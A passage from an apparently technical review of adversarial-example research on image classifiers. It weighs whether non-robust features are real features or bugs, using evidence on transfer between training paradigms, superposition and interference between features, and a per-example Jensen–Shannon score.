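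When the starting images were photographs instead of noise, the contrastive learner's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 41.8%, while the supervised network's rose slightly, to 22.2%. One would expect the contrastive learner's accuracy to drop if visible content competes with the faint signal for a place in the representation.

The other two rows fit the thesis less well. Features from the masked-modelling network were almost as useful to a contrastive learner as to another masked-modelling network, with a difference of half a point. Features from the diffusion network were clearly more useful within their own paradigm, but the comparison changes the architecture as well as the training objective. The masked-modelling network was a small vision transformer and the diffusion model a U-Net, while the other networks were ResNets. Architecture can matter even when the paradigm stays the same, since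 ResNet-18 and VGG-16 learned very differently from the same perturbations in earlier experiments by Waseda and colleagues.

### Do attacks cross between paradigms?

If different training paradigms learn different non-robust features, adversarial examples made for one should seldom fool another. To test this, Li and colleagues added a linear head to the encoder from each paradigm, attacked each classifier using the same classification loss, and tested the adversarial examples on the other classifiers. They also included two more supervised networks, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3. The examples transferred well among the three supervised architectures but poorly between paradigms, even when the supervised and contrastive encoders had the same architecture. They concluded that the paradigm affects transfer much more than the architecture does.

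That conclusion is limited because the experiment compared different architectures only among supervised networks. It did not test whether adversarial examples would transfer as easily between two contrastive networks with different architectures.

They also varied the aim of the attack. Contrastive learning minimises a loss called InfoNCE, which for one copy of an image is

−log( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) )

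Here z and z⁺ are the representations of two copies of the same image, the zⱼ are the representations z is compared with, s measures similarity, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when z is more similar to z⁺ than to the other representations. An attacker can raise this loss instead of the classification loss, then check how often the classifier still gets the label right. SimCLR puts a small network, the projector, between the encoder and the loss, and the attack can include or omit it.

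| What the attack raises | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary images) | 78.5% |
| InfoNCE, with projector and random image changes | 70.3% |
| InfoNCE, with projector only | 70.2% |
| InfoNCE, with random image changes only | 71.1% |
| InfoNCE alone | 59.8% |
| Distance between the old and new representations | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues interpret the first contrastive attack as a case of poor transfer between paradigms. They add that the distinction between paradigms "is not absolute", because the attack did more damage as they simplified it. The result may instead reflect the attack's different goal. Raising InfoNCE makes a picture of a dog less similar to other copies of itself, but the head can still label the picture "dog" even after a large change of this kind. On this reading, the 70.3% figure shows that an attack aimed at one result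 often misses another, not that the encoder keeps separate features for the two objectives. The experiment that varied the encoder and kept the classification loss is better evidence about features.

They also point out that self-supervised representations classify ordinary photographs well, and see the contrast with poor adversarial transfer as further evidence of shortcuts. Adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images, so good performance on natural images guarantees nothing about them. But the same contrast could appear if each encoder had its own bugs, so poor transfer can't distinguish shortcuts from bugs. Ruling out pure bugs requires the relabelled-dataset results, in which a second network of the same paradigm learns something that works on ordinary images.

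### Must a real feature serve every objective?

Concluding from these results that non-robust features are "not real features" requires assuming that a truly useful feature works under many objectives. Li and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, since the features people use seem to have this property.

Even a robust feature that people rely on, such as colour, could do badly under contrastive learning because the method teaches the encoder to discard it. SimCLR normally recolours its copies of each image at random, so training rewards the encoder for ignoring colour. Yet colour is the easiest way to tell a lemon from a lime, and a small perturbation can't turn yellow into green.

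A low score under an objective without labels doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who defined usefulness as correlation with the label. But it limits what one can infer from the original experiment, because a pattern can correlate with the label without being one that learners in general would pick up from the images.

### Erased by cropping, masking and noise

Self-supervised methods deliberately corrupt their training images, but a rough calculation suggests that any resulting loss of faint signals isn't the whole explanation. MAE usually hides three quarters of each image. If a perturbation of length 0.5 is spread evenly, the visible quarter still contains a perturbation of length 0.25. If the corruption is instead random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, about 25 brightness steps, a detector that knew the perturbation's exact direction would measure a signal of 0.5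 against noise of 0.1. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the signal would be no larger than the noise.

The contrastive learner's 60.0% is more direct evidence, because it learned from faint patterns despite the cropping and recolouring. But those patterns came from another contrastive encoder trained with the same changes, and that encoder could have become sensitive only to patterns that survive them. A supervised network usually trains with small shifts and mirror images, so it may rely on patterns that SimCLR's harsher changes destroy.

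One could test this by training a supervised network on the non-robust dataset with SimCLR's image changes. If its accuracy dropped to around 34%, the cropping and recolouring would be enough to explain the contrastive result without the training objective. Li and colleagues varied the image changes in supervised training, but on the robust dataset.

### The choice of minimum

The cross-paradigm score is a minimum over training paradigms, so adding a paradigm can lower it but never raise it. For CIFAR-10's non-robust features, the score would be 0.512 with only supervised learning and diffusion, 0.433 with contrastive learning in place of diffusion, and 0.307 with all four paradigms. Adding an objective that required only the average colour of an image would push the score for an animal's shape down towards chance, even though shape is a real feature.

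The ranking of robust and non-robust features is more reliable than the exact figures. Robust features outperform non-robust ones under each of the three self-supervised paradigms on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, averaging over the paradigms would give 0.85 for robust features and 0.54 for non-robust ones.

### Backdoors and shortcuts

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a meaningless pattern, such as a small white square, to some training images and labels them all "truck". The network learns to classify images with the square as trucks, which shows that a pattern can help with classification without meaning anything.

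The analogy fails on unaltered test images. Ordinary photographs of trucks have no white square, so a network that had learned only the square would do no better than chance on them. But a supervised network trained on the non-robust version of CIFAR-10 reached 91% of the accuracy it would have had if trained on the original images, so what it learned was already present in unaltered photographs.

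"Shortcut" is a better word if it means a feature such as a grassy background that helps a network recognise cows. The grass is a real regularity in the photographs, but it stops helping when a cow stands on a beach. This kind of shortcut is a useful feature with a narrow range, so it also fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The remaining dispute is about how narrow that range is.

### Clean and corrupted medical images

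Mouton and colleagues trained supervised networks only on relabelled adversarial examples from five medical image datasets. The networks scored well above chance on all five, even when the perturbation budget was doubled to 8/255. But when tested on images with changed contrast, added noise, blur or heavy compression, they did only marginally better than chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays.

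This result was not guaranteed, because non-robust features are defined by their response to worst-case perturbations, and some could still withstand blur. Networks trained on ordinary images also lost accuracy, as the table shows. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides), standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
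| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The corrupted images also help address the leakage problem that Goh identified in tests with random targets. If the new networks had mainly learned leaked robust features, they should have kept more of their accuracy under corruption, as the adversarially trained networks did. Their accuracy fell to near chance on those four datasets, which suggests that leakage was not its main source. Leakage could still explain the result on PneumoniaMNIST, where the networks kept their accuracy.

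So the features in these images are predictive but stop working after changes that wouldn't stop a doctor from reading the images, as one would expect of a shortcut. They are harder to call unreal, though, because discouraging their use lowered scores on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points. All the corruptions were artificial. Mouton and colleagues note that images from an independent source would be a further test, and that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. All their networks were supervised convolutional classifiers, so the results don't directly show what happens under other training methods. But they make it more plausible that erasure partly explains the self-supervised results, since noise and blur destroyed most of what these supervised networks had learned.

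### Recognising a single class

In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the labels but changed the task. Their classifiers had to recognise drones and reject everything else, including kinds of object absent from the training data. Each classifier had a frozen encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, and a small trainable head. They attacked these classifiers, gave the altered images random target labels, and trained new heads on those images.

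The new classifiers were almost perfect on altered test images with two of the encoders, MobileNetV3 and ResNet18, but did no better than chance at the larger budgets with the third, EfficientNetB0. Lau and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are useful for only some encoders, regardless of the encoder's size or robustness.

Accuracy on altered images is the wrong measure of usefulness, though. The old and new classifiers shared a frozen encoder, so a perfect score shows only that the attack shifts the encoder's output consistently. A new classifier can learn that shift whether or not it has anything to do with drones. On ordinary images, with the largest budget, all three new classifiers were close to chance. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks drones above other objects, was between 0.034 and 0.039, compared with 0.035 for guessing.

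Those results are not clear evidence of bugs because the perturbations were large, with budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 in the L-infinity norm. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph a uniform grey, so the altered image may no longer show its original subject. The EfficientNetB0 result may also be a failure of training. At the largest budget, the model's score on ordinary images equalled the guessing rate in every comparison and did not vary over three runs, as happens when a classifier gives every image the same output.

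At the more usual budget of 4/255, the new ResNet18 classifier separated drones from birds with an average precision of 0.496, compared with 0.256 for guessing and 0.975 for the classifier trained on the original images. Some useful signal was therefore present even at this budget. The attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because its step size of 0.1 was more than six times the budget.

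### Large pretrained encoders

Training without labels does not remove the vulnerability. The classifier in the earlier table had an accuracy of 0.8% under the attack on the classification loss, and larger encoders are no better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested how well two models judge the similarity of images: CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The standard versions of both had an accuracy near zero under attack.

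Contrastive encoders also appear to learn non-robust features during normal training. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) introduced *implicit feature modification*, a technique that alters representations during contrastive training to make an encoder use a wider range of features. It strengthened the encoder's robust features and did not significantly affect how well the encoder learned non-robust ones.

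Evidence on transfer between large encoders is mixed. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports a "universal vulnerability" of CLIP with consequences for pretrained encoders and the large vision-language models that use them, which suggests that much of the weakness is shared. *VEAttack* (2025) found that perturbations made against an adversarially trained version of CLIP reduced the performance of vision-language models with the ordinary CLIP encoder by 58.5% on average, while perturbations made against ordinary CLIP had little effect on the robust encoders. The paper explains this by saying that standard models leave room for "model-specific fragile features". But robust encoders resist most small perturbations, whether or not these are specific to one model, so testing the perturbations on a second ordinary encoder would better show whether they are model-specific.

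*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) comes closer to such a test. ALIGN, like CLIP, learns by matching images to captions, but its architecture is quite different. It withstood adversarial images made with CLIP well enough that the paper calls the effect "proxy adversarial robustness". Transfer can therefore be weak between two networks trained under the same paradigm, which counts against the view that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture. However, CLIP and ALIGN were also trained on different datasets, which could explain the weak transfer instead.

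## Interference between features that share dimensions

Two networks can also store the same features in different arrangements, and the arrangement can make a network vulnerable. Each layer represents an image as a fixed number of values, its dimensions, and a network often has more features to represent than a layer has dimensions. It can fit the extra ones in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other slightly, and an attacker can make many slight interferences add up. The resulting adversarial examples are hard to classify as bugs or features, because they change real features of the data but fool the network because of how it stores those features.

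### How superposition works

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed features sharing dimensions in small networks trained to reconstruct a list of features after passing it through a narrow layer. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often each feature is absent. If the features are usually present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when features seldom occur together, so storing more of them lowers the average error.

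Suppose feature i is present with strength aᵢ and the network stores it along a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer then contains the sum h of all the vectors aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j back, the network takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is the interference, which is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. On ordinary inputs the interference is small because most of the aᵢ are zero. But an attacker can choose an input for which many small terms have the same sign.

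In these toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition gives the lowest average error even with unlimited data. Superposition therefore differs from memorised labels and leftover random weights, which arise by chance from a particular sample or training run. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

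### An attack on four classes

In an invented example, a network stores the evidence for classes 1 to 4 in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are the two opposite pairs from the toy model. Each class's score is the dot product of the stored vector and that class's direction, so the score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3. Classes 2 and 4 oppose each other in the same way.

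| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| New evidence | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New score | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. If the network had four dimensions, it could give every class its own perpendicular direction. The scores would then equal the evidence, so class 1 would score highest, 0.45 to 0.35, and the perturbation would fail.

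Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the perturbation of a given length that does most to raise the target's score relative to the source's. If a network stores and reads each class along the same direction w, the best change to the evidence for class i is proportional to

wᵢ · (w_target − w_source)

In the example, w_target − w_source is (−1, 1), and the four dot products are −1, +1, +1 and −1, matching the pattern in the table. Lowering the evidence for class 1 and raising it for class 2 would help against any classifier. The other two changes work only because the features share dimensions, since adding evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 and removing evidence for class 4 raises the score of class 2. All four changes contribute equally, so interference accounts for half of the total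 effect.

An attacker can also change the prediction through interference alone. Suppose the attacker raises the evidence for class 3 by 0.35 and removes all the evidence for class 4. Classes 1 and 2 keep their original evidence of 0.60 and 0.20, but their scores become 0.15 and 0.20, so the network again predicts class 2. This perturbation has to be longer, at 0.40 instead of 0.30.

### Tests with known features

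Stevinson and colleagues built a similar task in which each input is a list of evidence values, most of them zero, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This let them recompute the true class after an attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged. They trained linear networks with a narrow middle layer and compared the perturbations found by PGD with those given by the formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about 0.

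This agreement is not very surprising, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. The two would agree even without superposition, but the perturbation would then change only the source and target classes.

Varying the amount of compression is a better test. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts. The table gives robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension rises.

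| Middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension, perhaps because ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the true class also lower it. Within each row, the number of classes rises along with the compression, and more classes could make the task more fragile on their own. Comparing the two rows largely removes this problem. Robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions, so most of that gap must come from the compression.

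In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

### Why these attacks can transfer

Whether an interference attack transfers depends on how the other network arranges its features. Suppose another network has the same four classes but makes class 1 the opposite of class 4, and class 2 the opposite of class 3. The perturbation in the table lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 equally and raises it for classes 2 and 3 equally, so the changes cancel within each pair. The two stored values stay at 0.40 and 0.10, and the network still predicts class 1. The attack works exactly as before on a network that keeps the original pairs but rotates all the directions by the same angle, because rotation does not change dot products.

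Separately trained networks may arrange their features in the same way because of the data. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tend to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together, and opposite directions for features that never do. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts under each of three conditions, and tested whether attacks transferred between the networks.

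| Evidence in the training data | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 33% |
| Classes linked in a ring, each occurring most often with its neighbours | 98% |

Independent evidence lets each network choose its own arrangement. The ring leaves almost no choice except rotation, so nearly every attack transfers.

These results make transfer between networks weaker evidence that adversarial examples are features. In World 2, an attack transfers because it adds patterns that both networks have learned to associate with the target class. With interference, an attack can transfer because both networks have packed their features in the same way. The attack that changed only classes 3 and 4 would make every network with the original arrangement predict class 2, without adding any evidence for that class. It still isn't an adversarial bug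 in the strict sense, since evidence for class 3 is a useful feature of the data.

Ordinary attacks will usually combine the two mechanisms. If the class directions have equal length, an attack that follows the formula always adds some evidence for the target, so an attacker would have to deliberately avoid adding it to exploit interference alone. The data are also part of the explanation, because their correlations determine which arrangement the networks share. Nakkiran's ensemble would not distinguish a weakness caused by a shared arrangement from a feature, since all eleven networks would respond to it.

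Something similar may happen in language models. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, share some patterns of interference between features with unrelated meanings, and that interventions based on those patterns also work on other models.

### Image classifiers

To look for the same pattern in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the image towards each class and compared this with the formula's prediction. They left out the source and target classes because those would have matched automatically. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five, and 0.16 with ten, where each class could have its own direction. With ResNet-50s, it fell from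 0.80 to 0.33 over the same range. Those networks classified at least 94% of ordinary images correctly at every width, so poor accuracy does not explain the trend.

The highest correlations are partly a result of the setup. If all ten scores depend on the same two values, a perturbation can change them in only two independent ways, and a successful attack must raise the target's score relative to the source's. Some agreement with the formula would therefore appear whatever happened in the rest of the network.

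The vision transformers' robust accuracy is a bigger problem for the theory. Under L-infinity attacks of up to 2/255, it was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a general lack of capacity cannot explain this, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. But interference in the last layer cannot be the main cause either, because the networks stayed about as vulnerable even though the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The attack overturned about 80% of the correct predictions with two dimensions and 85% with ten.

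Superposition in earlier layers could account for the remaining vulnerability, but so could any of the other causes. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. That may be interference in a tightly constrained network, but a different weakness in another network, such as memorised wrong labels, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares.

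A network can also crowd its features into a few dimensions without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights, the transformers used about 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Their standard training recipe used the weakest penalty, though, so ordinary training showed little of the predicted pattern.

The evidence that similar arrangements of classes explain transfer between image classifiers is also incomplete, because Stevinson and colleagues report transfer rates only for the synthetic task. Different training runs on CIFAR-10 produced similar arrangements, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. They suggest that this happens because the networks confuse the same pairs of classes. When they started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which reached almost 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the arrangement varied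 randomly from run to run. If shared arrangements were the main reason for transfer, attacks should transfer less well between such accurate networks.

### Superposition after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about twice as large after standard training as after adversarial training.

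That doesn't establish which change causes the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* used the same kind of toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which the standard network stored all 100. A weak feature could never exceed 0.2, while the attack budget was roughly 1, so an attack could overwhelm any of them. In this setting, the network becomes robust by dropping its non-robust features, and the reduction in superposition is a by-product. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so its features are only analogous to those of Ilyas and colleagues.

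Nobody has a list of the features in an ordinary image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation of the original network from only a few of them. With the same number of dictionary entries, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately than those of a standard ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. Another possibility is that adversarially trained networks ignore fine detail, which might make their activations easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

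They also counted how many dictionary entries were active when the ResNet18 received an adversarial example. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. In earlier stages the average rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. An attack that nudges many overlapping features should have this effect, but an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations may also need more entries to describe any unusual activation. A single-step attack, which is usually weaker, raised the count in the last stage by only 2%. Testing equally unusual activations that don't come from an attack would help separate the two explanations.

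Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly a network spreads its activity over the dictionary:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activity. If ten entries are equally active, F is 10, and if one entry accounts for nearly everything, F is close to 1. Adversarial training of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 lowered F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In general, wide networks with easy tasks gained features and narrow networks with hard tasks lost them. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced superposition everywhere.

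A network that stores more features may still have less harmful interference if it arranges them better. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, and they suspect that some arrangements are safer than others. Bereska and colleagues treat F as a proxy that is useful for comparisons, not as a literal count of features.

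All of this evidence comes from changing a network's robustness and observing how its superposition changes. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network to test whether its robustness changes too. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer, but this controls only the overlap between class directions and leaves the earlier layers to arrange their features as before.

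### Can interference explain the relabelled-dataset result?

Gorton and Lewis say that superposition can explain the relabelled-dataset result, among other facts. They suggest that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", so a new network trained on the attacks learns something that works on ordinary images. They offer no experiment to support this, but the four-class example shows what would have to be true for this explanation to hold.

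Suppose an attacker alters many inputs towards random targets, using the best perturbation each time. Every attack aimed at class 2 raises the evidence for class 2 and lowers the evidence for class 4. The changes to classes 1 and 3 cancel on average, because attacks that start from class 1 change them in one direction and attacks that start from class 3 change them in the opposite direction. A new linear network trained on these inputs can learn to score class 2 as the original network does, by its evidence minus the evidence for class 4, and will then do well on ordinary inputs. But every perturbation also contains real evidence for its target, so Ilyas and colleagues' account explains the result equally well.

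Attacks that use only interference distinguish the bug explanation from the feature explanation. To make class 1 look like class 2, the attacker raises the evidence for class 3 and lowers it for class 4. To make class 3 look like class 2, the attacker raises the evidence for class 1 and again lowers it for class 4. A new network that represented the four kinds of evidence separately would learn from these examples that evidence for class 1 or class 3 indicates class 2, and it would misclassify ordinary inputs.

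If the new network instead packed the classes into the same two opposite pairs, every attack aimed at class 2 would raise its second value, as would real evidence for class 2. It would therefore learn to associate a high second value with class 2 and would classify ordinary inputs correctly, even though it had never seen any added evidence for class 2.

Interference alone can therefore produce the relabelled-dataset result, but only if the new network arranges its features much as the original did. The altered photographs keep most of the correlations found in ordinary ones, which makes a similar arrangement more likely. However, the new labels change which features are worth storing, which could make the arrangements differ. Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task would be a good test, because an experimenter can alter the inputs without changing the evidence for the source and target classes,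 train a new network on them, and compare its arrangement with the original.

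## Telling the two kinds apart in a given example

The relabelled-dataset test gives a single accuracy for tens of thousands of altered images, so it can show that some of them contain useful features, but not which ones. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues proposed a score for each example, based on the same idea as Nakkiran's attack. They retrained the attacked network from other random initializations and measured how much a perturbation changed the new networks' outputs.

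### The Jensen–Shannon measure

Suppose an attacker has altered an image x into x′ to fool a network. Crawford and colleagues train four more networks with the same design, data and procedure, and average their outputs. The average, written f̃(x), is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The score is

JSΔ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. By the usual definition, one takes the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 of two lists P and Q and computes

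JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) )

This is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no class in common. The divisor ρ is the average distance between an ordinary image of the true class and an ordinary image of the target class. Without it, the score would depend on the networks' confidence, because confident networks give outputs that are further apart for any two classes.

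A score near 0 means the perturbation fools the attacked network but hardly affects the others, so the example counts as an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the ensemble's output as much as swapping the photograph for one of the target class would. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changed a feature of the data.

In an invented example with three classes, an attacker alters a photograph of a dog in several ways, each of which makes the attacked network classify it as a frog. The table gives the average output of the four other networks. For simplicity, we assume that every ordinary photograph of a frog gets the output in the second row, so ρ is 0.817.

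| Image | Dog | Frog | Truck | Distance from original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dog | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary frog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.817 | 1 |
| Altered dog A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.619 | 0.76 |
| Altered dog B | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Altered dog C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.10 |

For dog B, the midpoint is (0.89, 0.06, 0.05). The two sums in the formula are 0.00136 and 0.00122. Their average is 0.00129, whose square root is 0.036. Dividing by 0.817 gives 0.04, so B is a bug. Dog A is mostly a changed feature.

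Dog C shows how strict the measure is. Crawford and colleagues report how many examples score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Here the ensemble reaches 0.10, the loosest threshold, after moving only five percentage points from "dog" to "frog". An ensemble that began with almost no confidence in "frog" would reach it after moving about two. If the ensemble still gave "dog" 80%, the score would be 0.18, too high to count as a bug under any of the thresholds, even though the attack had clearly failed to transfer.

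Intermediate scores are also ambiguous, because the formula averages the networks' outputs before comparing anything. Suppose two of the four networks switch completely to "frog" and the other two do not change. The average is then 0.475 each for dog and frog, and the score is 0.54. The score would be the same if all four networks gave 0.475 to each animal. In the first case the attack has changed a feature that only half the networks use, and in the second it has half-changed a feature that they all use. Scoring each network separately would distinguish the two cases.

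### Flips, crops and sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues had two reasons to expect the score to track useful features. First, new networks learn from ordinary PGD examples but not from Nakkiran's non-transferring ones, as their replication confirmed. Second, they trained their CIFAR-10 networks with augmentations, which are random changes to the training images that let a network see many versions of each. They used mirror images, random crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and shifts of colour. Such training favours features that survive these changes, so an attack that uses those features should survive them too.

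To check this, they attacked test images with a budget of 16/255, using both ordinary PGD and Nakkiran's loss, and then applied the training augmentations to the perturbed images. The table shows the attacked network's predictions.

| Altered images | Target class | True class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary PGD, then augmentation | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 2.4% |
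| Non-transferring, then augmentation | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The way the non-transferring images were made probably exaggerates this large contrast. Nakkiran's loss also favors evidence for the true class, which helps return the network to the right answer once a slight rotation disrupts the delicate part of the perturbation. Bugs found by ordinary PGD would lack this evidence. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255 also goes far past the point where the label changes, and a network that is very confident in the wrong class can lose some confidence without changing its answer. A fairer test would compare how often low-scoring and high-scoring examples revert when both come from ordinary PGD with a smaller budget.

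Attackers can also design perturbations to be stable. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared two attacks in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a study of 60 networks that classify pictures of faces as genuine or manipulated. One attack was designed to produce perturbations that keep working on average under small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. It fooled other detectors 19.52% of the time, compared with 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that does not optimize for this stability. This fits the idea that stable perturbations transfer better, but the first attack was also designed to produce a wider margin of confidence, which could have improved transfer by itself.

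Instability under small changes suggests that bugs occupy narrow pockets of the input space. Crawford and colleagues plotted how the loss changed as they moved an image in two random directions, using the loss for the target class if the image was adversarial. In their plots, the example with a low score sits at the bottom of a sharp pit, while the example with a high score lies in a basin that curves about as gently as the one around an ordinary photograph. Each plot shows a single image, so the plots illustrate the claim but don't measure how general it is.

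Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured a related quantity over more images, the curvature of the decision boundary. This boundary is the surface where a network's predicted class changes. On CIFAR-10, it curved more between a test image and an adversarial example than between two test images. They didn't separate adversarial examples that transfer between networks from those that don't, so strong curvature may be typical of adversarial examples in general, not only of bugs. They also found similar curvature in networks trained from different random starts, so standard training seems to produce sharply curved places regularly, even if the position of each one is accidental.

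### How often ordinary attacks find bugs

Crawford and colleagues then used the score to count bugs among the successful examples of an ordinary targeted PGD attack with 100 steps. They attacked a standard ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet18 trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos.

| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
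| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 47.7% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.5% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

With the smallest budget, most successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network were bugs at the 0.10 threshold. At 8/255, the budget researchers use most often on CIFAR-10, almost none were. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller perturbation than a change of features, and that PGD tends to change features once the budget is large enough. They find this unsurprising, because predictive features shaped the loss most during training and PGD follows the gradient of that loss. In a separate measurement,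 changing the data features of the standard CIFAR-10 network took an average of 0.013 per value, or 3.3/255, which is about the budget at which the share of bugs starts to fall steeply.

The percentages are shares of successful attacks, and the number of successes changes with the budget. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, so PGD fools it on about 28% of all test images at 1/255 and about 90% at 3/255. Multiplying such rates by the shares in the last column shows that PGD finds a bug for roughly 18% of all images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255, 14% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The number of bugs doubles from 1/255 to 3/255 even though their share of the successes drops.

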